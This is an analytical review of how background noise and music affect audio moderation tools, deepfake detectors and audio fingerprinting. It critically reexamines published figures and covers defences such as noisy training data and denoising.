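In the English tests, the two products together missed 8 of 326 seed clips once noise was added, while the academic model missed 36 of 165. If that model was Roblox's, it judged the sound directly, whereas Wang and colleagues believe that most of the products transcribe speech first. A transcript-based detector with a good speech recogniser may handle moderate noise better than a direct audio classifier without suitable training. But the comparison includes only one academic model, so its size or training data could equally explain the gap.

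Wang and colleagues don't report the transcripts or scores behind the products' labels, so readers can't tell whether noise removed a key word, led voice activity detection to discard the speech or pushed a score below the threshold. Random variation in the labels between submissions probably didn't cause the misses, because one of the other edits produced none in eight of the 12 combinations, and such variation should have caused some there too.

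### The effect on recall

To see what noise does to the share of harmful clips caught, the EFR has to be combined with the product's performance on unedited clips:

recall with noise = r × (1 − EFR) + (1 − r) × g

r is the recall on unedited clips, and g is the share of originally missed clips that the product flags after noise is added. The researchers edited only clips that the product had caught, so g is unknown. Setting it to zero gives the lowest possible recall. Each count below is the number of seed clips multiplied by the EFR.

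| Product and category | Caught unedited, out of 100 | Lost to noise | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| An English product, abuse | 79 | 6 | 73 |
| Another English product, sexual content | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| A Chinese product, insults | 86 | 1 | 85 |
| The same Chinese product, sexual content | 97 | 26 | 71 |
| The same Chinese product, spam | 50 | 19 | 31 |

In the first row, the product missed 21 abusive clips without noise and another six when noise was added. Its operator would gain more from fixing the original misses than from making the product immune to noise. For spam, noise cut the number of clips caught from 50 to 31, a serious loss for a product that already missed half.

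The true recall could be slightly higher, because the researchers edited only the clips that a product had caught and so could not see whether noise would make it flag clips it had missed. Noise might push a clip from just below the threshold to above it, especially if the recogniser inserts a suspicious word. If noise caused the spam detector to flag one in ten of the clips it had missed, its recall would be 36% instead of 31%.

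In the eight of 12 combinations whose EFRs match their stated seed counts, the products caught 655 of 800 unedited clips and still caught 596 of those after noise was added. Recall fell from 81.9% to at least 74.5%. The effect was small for most of the products and categories. Of the 59 clips missed only after noise was added, 45 were sexual or spam clips submitted to the same Chinese product.

### How much chance there is in the figures

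Each combination had only 33 to 99 seed clips, so a few clips can change a percentage considerably. For example, the product lost 19 of 50 spam clips (38%), but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true loss rates on similar clips that are reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 26% to 52%.

A result of zero doesn't show that a product is immune to noise either. Adding noise caused no new misses among one English product's 88 abusive clips. If the true rate of such misses were 4.1%, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 0.041)^88, or about 2.5%, so rates up to about 4% remain compatible with the result. On a platform with a million such clips, a 4% rate would mean 40,000 additional misses.

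The difference between insults and sexual content in the Chinese product is too large to be chance. The interval is about 0% to 6% for insults and 19% to 36% for sexual content. These intervals account only for random variation in which sentences were tested, and the results could also differ with another voice, another noise or an update to the product.

### What the listeners judged

The team needed to show that the edited clips were still harmful, since otherwise the products' answers might have been right. They generated 22,071 edited clips and randomly sampled 2,000, pairing each with its original. Three annotators heard the clips one at a time in shuffled order and scored each from 1 to 5.

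| Judgement | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The clip is toxic | 4.91 |
| The clip is recognisable | 4.29 |
| The edit resembles what people do to get past moderation | 4.07 |

The annotators agreed closely, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.83. This statistic corrects for chance agreement. If it treats the five scores as separate categories, 0.83 means that two annotators gave the same score about 86% of the time.

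These scores support the claim that most of the edited clips remained harmful. The gap between 4.91 and 4.29 is plausible, since listeners can recognise abuse without catching every word. However, Wang and colleagues list only two questions, one about toxicity and one about realism, and don't explain how they obtained the recognisability score. A listener might call a clip recognisable because they can tell it contains speech, understand most of the words or get the general meaning.

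The researchers didn't ask anyone to write down the words, so the study didn't measure intelligibility. They also don't report a separate score for noise, and the average recognisability score of 4.29 across all edits could include a much lower score for noisy clips. If noisy clips made up a thirteenth of the sample and scored only 2, the other clips would need to average just 4.48 to produce the same overall result. Such a low score is unlikely because people usually cope well with moderate noise, but the published figures don't rule it out.

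The annotators also had more help than an ordinary listener. Every sentence in the sample came from a harmful clip, so they could have learned to expect toxic content. They may also have remembered the words from a clean version they had heard earlier, because the shuffling only kept the two versions from appearing together. A fairer test would mix in harmless sentences and give each listener only one version of each clip.

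### Figures that don't fit together

The abstract puts "up to" before the five headline figures, which suggests that they are the worst results for each product. The body of the paper describes them as averages, and the detailed results support this. Averaging the published rates for each product gives values within about five percentage points of the headline figures, while the highest rates for individual edits are much higher. The academic model's average is 45.7% in the abstract and 49.3% in the body.

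Another passage gives the highest rates for the commercial products as 84.8%, 75.9% and 82.5%, but the detailed results include several rates of 100%. The 82.5% is also the highest rate for Huawei's text filter in the 2023 text study. The conclusion of the audio study mentions eleven metamorphic relations instead of fourteen, and eleven was the number in the text study. Wang and colleagues probably adapted parts of the older paper without updating every number.

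A more important problem is that two of the three Chinese products have noise results for sexual content and spam that do not match the stated numbers of seed clips. One product has a reported EFR of 6.7% on 97 seed clips of sexual content, but six errors would give 6.2% and seven would give 7.2%. Two errors in 30 clips would give 6.7%. The same product's 6.7% for spam also fits 30 clips, not the stated 48. The other product's results fit 33 clips instead of the stated 53 for sexual content, and 13 instead of 33 for spam.

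The researchers may have tested only some of the seed clips, or the seed counts may come from a different round of testing. If the smaller numbers are right, four of the 12 noise results are based on a total of 106 clips instead of 231. The 23.1% for spam would be three errors in 13 clips, which is consistent with a true rate between about 8% and 50%. Leaving out all four results lowers the median from 6.7% to about 3.5%, but the range stays at 0% to 38%.

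The rule for selecting seed clips is also unclear. According to the text, the researchers excluded clips that all systems had labelled harmless. But the seed counts differ between products in the same language and category, which makes sense only if the researchers excluded, for each product, the clips it had missed. The recall figures above are based on the assumption that they did this.

### How loud was the noise?

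Wang and colleagues don't report a signal-to-noise ratio, the detail that matters most for interpreting the results. Losing a fifth of clips would be a serious fault at 25 dB but a good result at −5 dB, where the noise is stronger than the speech and even Parakeet, one of the strongest recognisers, made about six times as many errors as at 25 dB. Without the ratio, nobody can tell whether the products failed under noise that people barely notice or under noise that would also trouble human listeners.

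By contrast, *AudioJudge* (2025) states its noise levels. In one experiment, GPT-4o Audio judged which of two spoken chatbot answers was better as researchers gradually added white noise. At 1 dB, the model kept 85% of its verdicts for the answers it had chosen, 93% for those it had rejected and 73% of its ties. Random verdicts would have stayed the same about a third of the time. The task has little to do with harm, and an unchanged verdict isn't necessarily correct. Still, it shows that an audio-language model can keep most of its judgements under noise that listeners would find loud.

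The MTAM researchers added only random noise, not music or other voices, so their results apply much more to hiss than to a song or a busy game.

The synthetic voices also limit the results. Text-to-speech software pronounces words clearly and doesn't shout, mumble or talk over anyone, so with the same noise, a product would probably miss more clips of real arguments in voice chat. Written sentences read aloud may also lack the angry or sexual tone that could help a direct audio classifier recognise the harm when some words are missing.

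### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the same products or run a similar one on others. The paper cites the companies' documentation as it stood between September 2024 and January 2025, and the companies may have replaced their recognisers or classifiers since then. The exact percentages are therefore more useful for describing the versions tested than the products on sale in late 2026.

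Later studies cover parts of the question. Kang and colleagues tested their own system, AudioGuard, with noise and overlapping sound, but they compared it with general audio-language models rather than commercial moderation services. They also built a set of harmless clips with suspicious sounds or words, such as sirens in films and sensitive terms in lessons. MTAM's tests of the commercial products included no comparable set, so they can't show whether noise increases false alarms. Ba and colleagues tested a commercial service, Yidun, but for harmful tone, not added noise.

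*Speech-based analysis of aggression in social content* has a design closer to MTAM's. The researchers turned offensive social media posts into recordings with simulated noise, transcribed them and compared how well language models classified the results at different levels of quality. This tests the last stage of a transcript-based detector on realistic transcription errors, but not a finished product with its own recogniser and threshold.

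Researchers could test the products better by borrowing the method of *MSI-Bench*, which mixed 96 background voices with foreground speech at seven fixed levels, from +8 to −8 dB. It used the same recordings at every level, so the differences between levels can't come from easier or harder sentences. Human listeners also did the same task as the models. By replacing the background voices with harmful clips, researchers could find the noise level at which a product starts to miss speech that people still understand.

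## Music, everyday sounds and copies of known recordings

Wang and colleagues tested moderation products only with random noise, but the harmful audio that platforms receive is more likely to contain songs, game effects and other voices. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well a moderation product detects abusive speech when music is playing over it at known levels. The closest measurements come from detectors of computer-generated or computer-altered speech.

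### Detectors of synthetic speech

Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detectors*, tested ten detectors on WaveFake, a collection of about 196 hours of speech from six speech generators. All ten were nearly perfect on the clean test clips, so almost any error on an altered clip was caused by the alteration. They added Gaussian noise (a steady hiss), recorded background noise or background music at SNRs from 5 to 40 dB.

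Li and colleagues also estimated how the altered clips would sound to people, using ViSQOL, a program that compares a clip with the original and scores its quality from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more generally means acceptable quality. Clips with music stayed above 3 even at 5 dB. The main conclusions cover only clips that scored at least 3, because they reasoned that people often ignore poor audio. That limit is sensible for deepfakes, which have to sound convincing. It is less sensible for threats, because a listener can understand every word of a recording that sounds bad, and ViSQOL does not estimate intelligibility.

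Within that limit, most of the detectors withstood added noise well, but performance fell considerably at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, where the speech still has about three times the power of the noise. The most robust detector used a model pretrained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech and kept its error rate fairly low even at that level. The performance of two older designs without such pretraining fell much more. Among the versions of Whisper that the team had retrained as deepfake detectors, larger models were more robust, although further increases in size helped less.

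Sound quality did not reliably predict how much an alteration harmed detection. One alteration that added no outside sound left the ViSQOL quality score above 4 but cut a detector's accuracy to 55.8%, barely better than guessing. Background noise and music had milder effects. In a small test of a commercial detector from ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, they caused failures only at strengths that noticeably degraded the clips. That test used ten clips for each alteration at each strength, so it could easily have missed rare failures.

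### Accuracy at a fixed threshold

Li and colleagues calculated accuracy at the threshold where the share of real clips a detector wrongly flags equals the share of fake clips it misses. The error rate at this threshold, called the equal error rate, measures how well the detector's scores separate real clips from fake ones. However, finding the threshold requires knowing which test clips are fake, whereas a moderation product has to use a threshold that its operator chose beforehand.

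The difference can be large. For example, in a smaller experiment in *XMAD-Bench*, Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the output of Whisper's encoder and tested it on real and synthetic Romanian speech with two levels of Gaussian noise.

| Added noise | Accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 80.8% | 4.6% |
| Strong | 68.7% | 5.9% |

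On clean clips, the detector was right 75.7% of the time at its actual threshold and would have been right about 98% of the time at the ideal one. Moderate noise raised accuracy but more than doubled the equal error rate, probably because it made real and synthetic speech harder to tell apart but also shifted the scores so that fewer clips fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The accuracy figures fit Ciobanu and colleagues' conclusion that moderate noise does not affect performance, but the equal error rates do not.

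Something similar could happen in moderation. Noise that raises all scores would increase both recall and false alarms, and this would look like an improvement in a test that used only harmful clips.

The strong noise also made some words difficult for people to distinguish. Its exact SNR is unknown because Ciobanu and colleagues give the noise level on its own, not relative to the speech. The detector's accuracy fell more from a change of speakers and speech generators than from noise. It was 99.9% on clips from the same sources as the training data, dropped 24 percentage points on clean clips with other speakers and generators, and dropped another seven points when strong noise was added.

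Music had already caused a problem when Ciobanu and colleagues were assembling the collection. Some of the real Arabic recordings came from YouTube and contained music, while the synthetic ones did not. A detector trained or tested on them might have used music as a sign that speech was real, so the team removed clips with more than 5% music. A moderation classifier could likewise learn to treat music as a sign that audio is harmful or harmless.

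### Why the percentages don't carry over

Masking sounds hide different evidence in deepfake detection and in moderation. Deepfake detectors rely on faint irregularities that a speech generator leaves in the waveform. Moderation depends mostly on words, since toxicity classification for voice relies heavily on what the speech means, according to Liu and colleagues. In some clips, moderation also depends on tone.

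Because of this difference, a moderation product could fail at a higher or lower SNR than a deepfake detector, and these experiments don't show which is more likely. Irregularities can run through an entire synthetic clip, so a deepfake detector still has plenty to examine when a song covers half of it, whereas a single drumbeat may cover the only violent word in a threat. But the irregularities are weak, and a soft hiss can cover them while every word remains clear.

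The comparison with human listeners is also reversed between deepfake detection and moderation. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,276 participants distinguished synthetic media from real media no better than chance, so a deepfake detector that loses some accuracy under music may still be far more useful than a listener. But when music causes a moderation product to miss a threat, the person threatened probably still heard it.

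The advantage of large pre-trained models is more likely to carry over, because some direct audio classifiers also use them. ToxiAlert, for example, is built on wav2vec 2.0, as was one of the ten detectors.

### One altered word in a longer clip

Huang, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Undetectable*, studied a task that is closer to moderation because the evidence can be confined to a word or two. They used speech-generating software to change one word or name in each 6-to-8-second recording. A detector trained only on clean clips then had to identify whether a clip had been edited and where. The team tested it with recorded background noise, once with the speech at least as strong as the noise and once with the noise at least as strong as the speech.

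The table gives the lowest and highest results across three versions of the test. The F1 score combines precision and recall, here for the short slices of audio that the detector marked as edited.

| | Clean | 0 to 10 dB | −10 to 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict on the whole clip | 99.3–99.6% | 76.9–90.1% | 68.9–86.5% |
| F1 for locating the edit | 92.7–97.4% | 43.9–58.5% | 23.3–34.1% |

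In the hardest version of the test, the detector's errors rose from 0.7% to 23.1%, even though the speech was at least as strong as the noise. Huang and colleagues call its verdicts on whole clips quite robust, which is generous because half of the test clips were genuine and guessing would be right half the time.

In that version, the genuine clips had also passed through part of the speech-generating software, so every clip contained general traces of the software and the detector had to rely on the edit itself. In an easier version, only the edited clips contained those traces, throughout their length, and the detector still got 90.1% right at 0 to 10 dB. Noise reduced accuracy more when less of the clip contained evidence of the edit. It should likewise impair detection of a single slur more than detection of a long tirade.

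The much steeper fall in the second row matters for human review because a product might correctly flag a ten-minute recording that contains music but point the moderator to the wrong ten seconds. A moderator who hears nothing harmful there may dismiss the flag.

### Audio-language models in 2025 and 2026

More tests of general audio-language models have used everyday sounds, but none combined music with harmful speech at controlled levels. In the *AudioJudge* experiment by Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), which used white noise rather than music or everyday sounds, GPT-4o Audio kept 73% to 93% of its verdicts on chatbot answers at 1 dB. Playing the same two answers in the opposite order, without noise, changed about 10% of the verdicts, so the noise was not dramatically more disruptive than this trivial change.

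That stability applies to judgements about words. Manakul and colleagues left questions about delivery out of the noise test because noise could change the correct answers. The model was poor at such questions even without added noise. With a basic prompt, it identified the faster of two recordings of the same speaker 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while people did so 77.8% of the time. A model like this might recognise a plainly worded threat under noise, but it would probably be unreliable at detecting a menacing tone, even in a clean recording.

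*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) used more realistic sounds. The researchers played café chatter with music, or forest sounds with birdsong and running water, under spoken questions and measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user's mistaken opinion. The background was half as loud as the speech, equally loud or twice as loud. They found no consistent relationship between its volume and sycophancy. They treat this part of the study as exploratory because they had only six pooled results for each combination of model, question set and measure. The finding is some evidence that background music doesn't severely impair a model's judgement, but a model can agree with a user just as readily after mishearing part of the question.

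*AHELM* (2025), a broad comparison of audio-language models, tests noise and toxicity separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed noisy speech best, with a word error rate of 3.9%. Specialised speech recognisers came second, third and fifth, ahead of most of the audio-language models. On toxic speech, every model did better in some languages than in others. Because the two tests used different recordings, a good result in both doesn't establish that a model can recognise toxicity in noise.

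The benchmark that Kang and colleagues built for AudioGuard is more relevant, because some of its more than 10,000 clips, which cover 17 languages, mix speech with other sounds. But many of those sounds are themselves harmful, such as screams, explosions and sexual noises, so they give a detector extra evidence instead of hiding the words. Kang and colleagues also kept unsafe clips only if ordinary transcript-based moderation had failed to flag them. This makes the benchmark demanding, but its results can't be used to estimate how often transcript-based detectors miss harmful speech in general.

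### When the background changes the meaning

Added sound can also help a listener interpret the words. Someone who shouts "Shoot! Shoot him the ball!" over squeaking shoes and a cheering crowd is playing basketball. If a speech recogniser misses "the ball", the background sound is the only remaining sign that the shout is harmless.

*AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether audio-language models take background sound into account when judging speech. Each item combines speech that would seem harmful on its own with a background that makes it innocent, so a refusal counts as an overreaction. Four language models voted on whether each combination was harmless, using written descriptions of the speech and background rather than the audio. This avoids disputes about poor recordings, but it doesn't establish that a person would recognise the background in the finished clip.

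The benchmark shows a weakness in moderating from transcripts that better speech recognition cannot correct. Even a perfect transcript of the basketball player's shout would leave out the crowd noise. The same background sounds can cause a miss in one clip by covering a word and prevent a false alarm in another by supplying context.

### Songs and lyrics

When the harmful words are sung, the music is part of the performance. Research on explicit songs mostly starts with written lyrics, which avoids the problem of hearing the words over the music. *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics* (2026) used a language model to score 1,259 songs. The model found sexual content in 623 of them, of which Spotify had marked only 167 (26.8%) as explicit.

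However, Spotify's label is a weak basis for comparison. The company relies on information from rights-holders and publishes no criteria, while the researchers counted any song with a score above zero. The gap therefore reflects different standards as well as songs that should have carried the label. A smaller project, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026), trained a language model on expert-labelled lyrics from 100 Spanish-language reggaeton and trap songs. The model's proposed uses include parental controls and advisory labels on streaming services.

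Neither project had to recover words sung over instruments. A platform can often obtain the lyrics of a commercial release, but a militant chant or a song that a user recorded at home may have no published text, so the platform depends on speech recognition. Collister and Huron's listeners misheard about a quarter of sung words even without accompaniment, and Whisper often outputs words for music even when no one is singing.

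Correctly recognised lyrics can cause a different error. If a song with violent lyrics plays behind a friendly conversation, a recogniser may add those lyrics to the transcript. Unlike the words that Whisper invents, the flagged words are in the recording, but nobody in the conversation said them. A moderator who sees only the text cannot tell the singer from the speaker. Whether the person who played the song is to blame depends on the platform's rules.

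### How an audio fingerprint finds a copy

Once a platform has judged a recording, it only needs to recognise copies of it. The simplest method is to store a code computed from the file's exact contents, but that code changes completely if one number in the waveform changes, so any added sound prevents a match.

An audio fingerprint uses features that are likely to survive such changes. The best-known design comes from Shazam, a service that identifies songs from a few seconds of sound, often in noisy places. It works as follows:

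1. The software converts a recording into a spectrogram and keeps only the peaks, which are points stronger than everything near them in time and frequency.
2. It pairs each peak with several that follow shortly afterwards. Each pair becomes a hash, a short code that combines the two frequencies and the time between them.
3. It stores every hash with the name of the recording and the time at which the pair occurs.
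4. When someone uploads a clip, the software computes hashes in the same way and looks for each one in the database.
5. For every hash it finds, it subtracts the time in the upload from the time in the stored recording. The result is a vote for the point in the stored recording where the upload begins.

In a true copy, the correct hashes all indicate the same starting point. The following invented example shows six hashes from an upload that combines part of a known speech with a song.

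| Pair of peaks | Time in upload | Time in stored speech | Vote for starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Hz, then 900 Hz after 0.3 s | 1.0 s | 41.0 s | 40.0 s |
| 600 Hz, then 1,500 Hz after 0.5 s | 2.2 s | 42.2 s | 40.0 s |
| 700 Hz, then 1,100 Hz after 0.4 s | 3.1 s | 17.6 s | 14.5 s |
| 900 Hz, then 650 Hz after 0.2 s | 4.5 s | 44.5 s | 40.0 s |
| 1,200 Hz, then 500 Hz after 0.6 s | 5.0 s | 63.2 s | 58.2 s |
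| 800 Hz, then 1,000 Hz after 0.3 s | 6.3 s | 46.3 s | 40.0 s |

Four votes place the start of the upload 40 seconds into the speech. The other two arose because notes in the song happen to resemble pairs elsewhere in the speech. Such accidental votes rarely coincide. If each were equally likely to fall on any of 1,000 starting points, the chance of four falling on the same one would be one in a billion (1/1,000³).

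A match can therefore survive heavy losses. Suppose a ten-second excerpt has 200 peaks, and the software pairs each with five later ones to make about 1,000 hashes. If a song hides 70% of the peaks, each peak has a 0.3 chance of surviving. A hash needs both of its peaks, so if peaks disappear independently, the number left is about:

1,000 × 0.3² = 90

All 90 surviving hashes from the speech match one recording at the same starting point, while the song's own hashes match many recordings at different times. A system that required 20 hashes to agree would still recognise the speech easily. If the song hid 90% of the peaks, only about ten hashes would survive and the system would miss the copy.

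A fingerprint system can identify a recording with 910 of the 1,000 hashes missing, because it only has to decide which recording it is. A transcript-based detector can't tolerate comparable losses, because one missing word can change its result. The peaks used to make the hashes are also the strongest points of the voice, so they are the most likely to remain above a masker. Listeners catch glimpses of speech at much the same points, so a masker that removes nearly all the peaks should also make the words hard to follow.

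### Why a new recording doesn't match

If the same person reads the same speech again, the fingerprint changes, because nobody repeats a sentence with exactly the same pitch and timing. A pair of peaks at 400 and 900 Hz, 0.3 seconds apart, might move to 430 and 870 Hz with a gap of 0.36 seconds, which produces a different hash. A few hashes may still match by accident, but their time offsets from the original won't agree, so the system won't identify the new reading as a copy.

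Fingerprints therefore suit harmful audio that spreads through copies, such as propaganda songs and recordings of attacks. They cannot detect a threat that someone has just spoken in a voice chat. A transcript-based detector is better suited to new speech because it can recognise the same words in a new voice.

A fingerprint also covers everything audible in the recording, including any music. If a platform fingerprints an extremist video with a pop song under the speech, some of the hashes will come from the song. A harmless upload of that song could then match enough of those hashes to trigger a false alarm, unless the platform removes them from the stored fingerprint or has a person check the match.

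### Known terrorist recordings

The largest public test of matching followed the attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook reported that it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them during upload. It found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had altered the video to avoid detection, while others had recorded their screens or filmed them with a phone.

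Visual matching missed some of these versions, so Facebook added audio matching. This helps because filming a screen changes the angle, size and colours of the picture, while the sound often remains recognisable despite noise in the room. Facebook's totals do not show how many copies audio matching caught. They also can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the company could count only the copies it found.

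Companies can help each other find such copies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body with a shared database of hashes. One member can add the hash of a terrorist image or video, and the others can search for it on their own services without exchanging the file. Each company decides for itself whether to remove what it finds. The method works only for material that a member has already found and judged, so companies need another way to catch the first copy.

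SoundCloud, an audio platform that lets anyone publish recordings, joined GIFCT in 2025. It screens uploads with audio and image matching, keyword checks and other automated tools, according to *Time to Stop the Music* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. SoundCloud's removals of terrorist content rose from 15,766 files in 2023 to 42,523 in 2025, and automated systems made slightly more than half of the 2025 removals. These figures combine all the automated methods, so the contribution of audio matching is unknown. The rise could also reflect more uploads of such material or more reports from users.

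FDD identified more than 550 songs on SoundCloud that it considered violations, most of them supporting Hamas. It relied mainly on titles, cover art, descriptions and comments, but also analysed the audio of 30 songs and found that all 30 glorified violent terrorism. SoundCloud has removed about 70% of the material since August 2025, though much of it had been available for months or years. This doesn't show that audio matching failed, because FDD doesn't report which songs SoundCloud already had on file.

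After SoundCloud removed a song that praised Hamas, FDD found another user's copy under a slightly different title. The memo presents the change of title as a way around automatic detection, but an audio fingerprint doesn't depend on the title. The copy dated from 2015, and a check during upload can't catch a copy that arrived before the platform stored the fingerprint. To find such copies, a platform has to search the recordings it already hosts each time it adds a fingerprint. TikTok may have had a similar gap in 2024, when Ayad found that videos reusing the sound of removed clips were still online.

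## Defences and what they cost

Fingerprinting only detects copies of recordings that a platform already has on file. A platform can catch new speech under noise or music by training its detector on such speech, cleaning the sound before running the detector, or having a person listen. Each of these methods has a drawback, which is often more false alarms.

### Training on noisy examples

A classifier works best on sounds that resemble its training data, so the most direct remedy is to add maskers to that data. Engineers mix noise, music or other voices into copies of labelled clips, and train the classifier to give each copy the same label as the original. Nobody has to label the copies. Liu and colleagues describe human labelling of voice toxicity as slow and expensive, and note that it exposes annotators to toxic content.

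When labels come from transcripts, transcribing the clean clip before adding music keeps the music from corrupting the labels. Engineers also need to add maskers to harmless clips, or the classifier could learn to treat noise as a sign of abuse.

Wang and colleagues tried retraining Roblox's open voice classifier. They couldn't retrain the commercial products because the companies give outsiders only the results, not the model. For each type of edit, they prepared 100 insulting, 100 sexual and 100 harmless clips, then used a fifth of the collection for training and another fifth for testing.

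| Test clips | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Insults with noise, missed | 35% | 0% |
| Sexual content with noise, missed | 60% | 10% |
| Harmless clips with noise, flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Insults with a nearly neutral edit, missed | 20% | 0% |
| Sexual content with a nearly neutral edit, missed | 35% | 10% |

The drop in misses under noise is too large to be due to chance, but only part of it comes from handling noise better. Before retraining, the classifier missed 20% of insults and 35% of sexual clips with either of two edits that barely change the sound, and it would probably have missed most of those clips without any edit. Noise therefore accounted for roughly 15 of the 35 percentage points for insults and 25 of the 60 for sexual content. After retraining, the classifier missed no more clips with noise than with the nearly neutral edits. The rest of the improvement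 came from recognising more of the test sentences in general.

The percentages are consistent with test groups of 20 clips for each edit and class, so the 35% would be seven clips. Zero misses in 20 clips is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 17%, and two misses in 20 is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

The classifier still missed 40% of insults with one type of edit, although Wang and colleagues' abstract describes the remaining error rate as nearly zero. That description is accurate for insults with noise. Across all the edits, the counts behind the percentages add up to a fall in misses from about 354 of 600 harmful clips to 40, and a rise in false alarms from about 4 of 300 harmless clips to 12. For one type of edit, false alarms reached 10%.

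The test may also have been too easy. Wang and colleagues balanced the classes in the training and test sets, but they don't say whether they kept all versions of a sentence in the same set. The edits came in 15 versions. If they used the same 100 sentences for every edit and picked a random fifth of the clips for training each time, a sentence in the noise test would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁴) of also being in the training data with some other edit. The classifier could then do well by memorising sentences. Dividing the sentences between training and testing before editing them would prevent this.

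The training and test clips also had the same kind of random noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained classifier would work with a song in the background. Deepfake researchers have used more varied maskers. In *Fake Speech Wild* (2025), a study of synthetic speech on social media, software randomly added speech, noise, music or room echo to each training clip, or left it unchanged. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested three pretrained speech models at controlled SNRs. Detectors that kept the pretrained model fixed performed badly in noise, and training it further on noisy clips helped most between 10 and 0 dB. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025), training on altered clips improved even a detector that already handled noise well.

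### Cleaning the sound first

Speech enhancement software reduces everything in a recording except speech. Source separation software splits a mixture into its parts, such as a voice and a band. Many of these programs calculate a multiplier for each cell of the spectrogram, close to 1 where they estimate speech and close to 0 where they estimate noise. If a voice and a guitar share a cell, no single multiplier can remove the guitar and keep the voice. The cleaned recording therefore has small gaps and distortions, called artefacts. These may not bother a listener, but a recogniser trained on ordinary noisy audio has had few examples of them.

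Four recent studies tested cleaning before speech recognition:

- Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, a technical report from the Indian health company EkaCare, added noise to 500 mock medical consultations. They ran four recognisers with and without a denoiser called MetricGAN+.
- Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, used a general separation model, SAM-Audio, before five sizes of Whisper.
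- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, tested two enhancers, both on noise similar to their training data and on recordings from buses, cafés and streets.
- Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, studied calls in which other people talk near the caller.

The table gives some of their word error rates.

| Recogniser and recordings | Cleaned with | Uncleaned | Cleaned |
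|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, consultations with background noise at 10 dB | MetricGAN+ | 8.82% | 25.83% |
| Parakeet, the same consultations | MetricGAN+ | 10.86% | 16.79% |
| Whisper base, English with everyday noise | SAM-Audio | 10.53% | 21.66% |
| Whisper, noise similar to the enhancer's training data | MP-SENet | 3.12% | 2.34% |
| Whisper, real buses, cafés and streets | MP-SENet | 6.48% | 15.75% |
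| wav2vec 2.0, the same real recordings | MP-SENet | 42.24% | 30.91% |
| Parakeet, real recordings with a second voice in the room | VoxLock | 23.19% | 4.99% |

Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and sound condition that Chondhekar and colleagues tested. It added 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points to the error rate on the original recordings, which had no added noise. But they used only one denoiser, and their loudest background noise was at 10 dB, where a good recogniser has little to gain from denoising.

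Islam and colleagues also found more errors in every combination, although SAM-Audio brought 72% of the English clips closer to the clean originals by a standard measure. Some of their baselines are hard to believe. The largest Whisper model had an error rate of 119% on the uncleaned English clips, more than ten times that of the much smaller base model, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The base model's result is more credible.

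Cleaning may replace noise with artefacts, which would explain the pattern in the table. Whisper and Parakeet were trained on large amounts of noisy audio, so artefacts can cause them more errors than the noise did. The version of wav2vec 2.0 in the test handles noise much worse, and the better enhancer reduced its errors, but the other raised its error rate on the real recordings to 58.99%. *Arabic ASR on the SADA Large-Scale Arabic Speech Corpus with Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found a similar split within one collection, where denoising helped on the clips with the most recognition errors and hurt on the easier ones. Training on noisy clips also worked better than training on denoised ones.

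Cleaning can still be part of a very good system. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that top systems in challenges on noisy speech combined a recogniser with an enhancer. But contestants can adjust both parts to the kind of recording used in the contest, while a platform can't predict what its users will upload.

One compromise is to mix the noisy and cleaned versions:

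blend = w × noisy + (1 − w) × cleaned

Li and colleagues calculate w from the recogniser's confidence, which is its estimate of how likely its words are to be right. If its confidence is 0.9 for the noisy version and 0.6 for the cleaned one, w is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. On the real recordings, blending cut Whisper's error rate from 6.48% for the noisy version alone to 5.86%. With the weaker enhancer, the blend's error rate was 6.60%, slightly worse than with no cleaning. The method needs no extra training, but the recogniser has to process each clip three times.

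### Removing music and other voices

Removing music is slow and can degrade the speech. *Sommelier* (2026), a pipeline that prepares recordings for training speech models, therefore removes music only from segments where a music detector's score exceeds 0.3. It separates speech from music in two-minute chunks, which gives much better results than using short segments. This suits uploaded files, but a moderator of live voice chat can't wait two minutes for each decision. The developers rejected the separation model SAM-Audio because it needed 0.73 seconds of computing on a data-centre processor for every second of audio.

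No study here tested music removal on spoken abuse, and the nearest evidence is from singing. In *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025), better separation reduced the number of wrongly substituted words, but the overall error rate hardly changed on one of the two song collections. Artefacts from the separation could also cause Whisper to invent text.

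Separation helps most against competing voices. An ordinary noise suppressor keeps them because they are speech too. A voice isolator such as VoxLock takes a sample of the main speaker from the call and removes all other voices. Across nine sets of recordings, Zolkepli measured average error rates of 46.76% without processing, 38.81% with a real-time noise remover, 18.04% with VoxLock and 14.77% with his own isolator.

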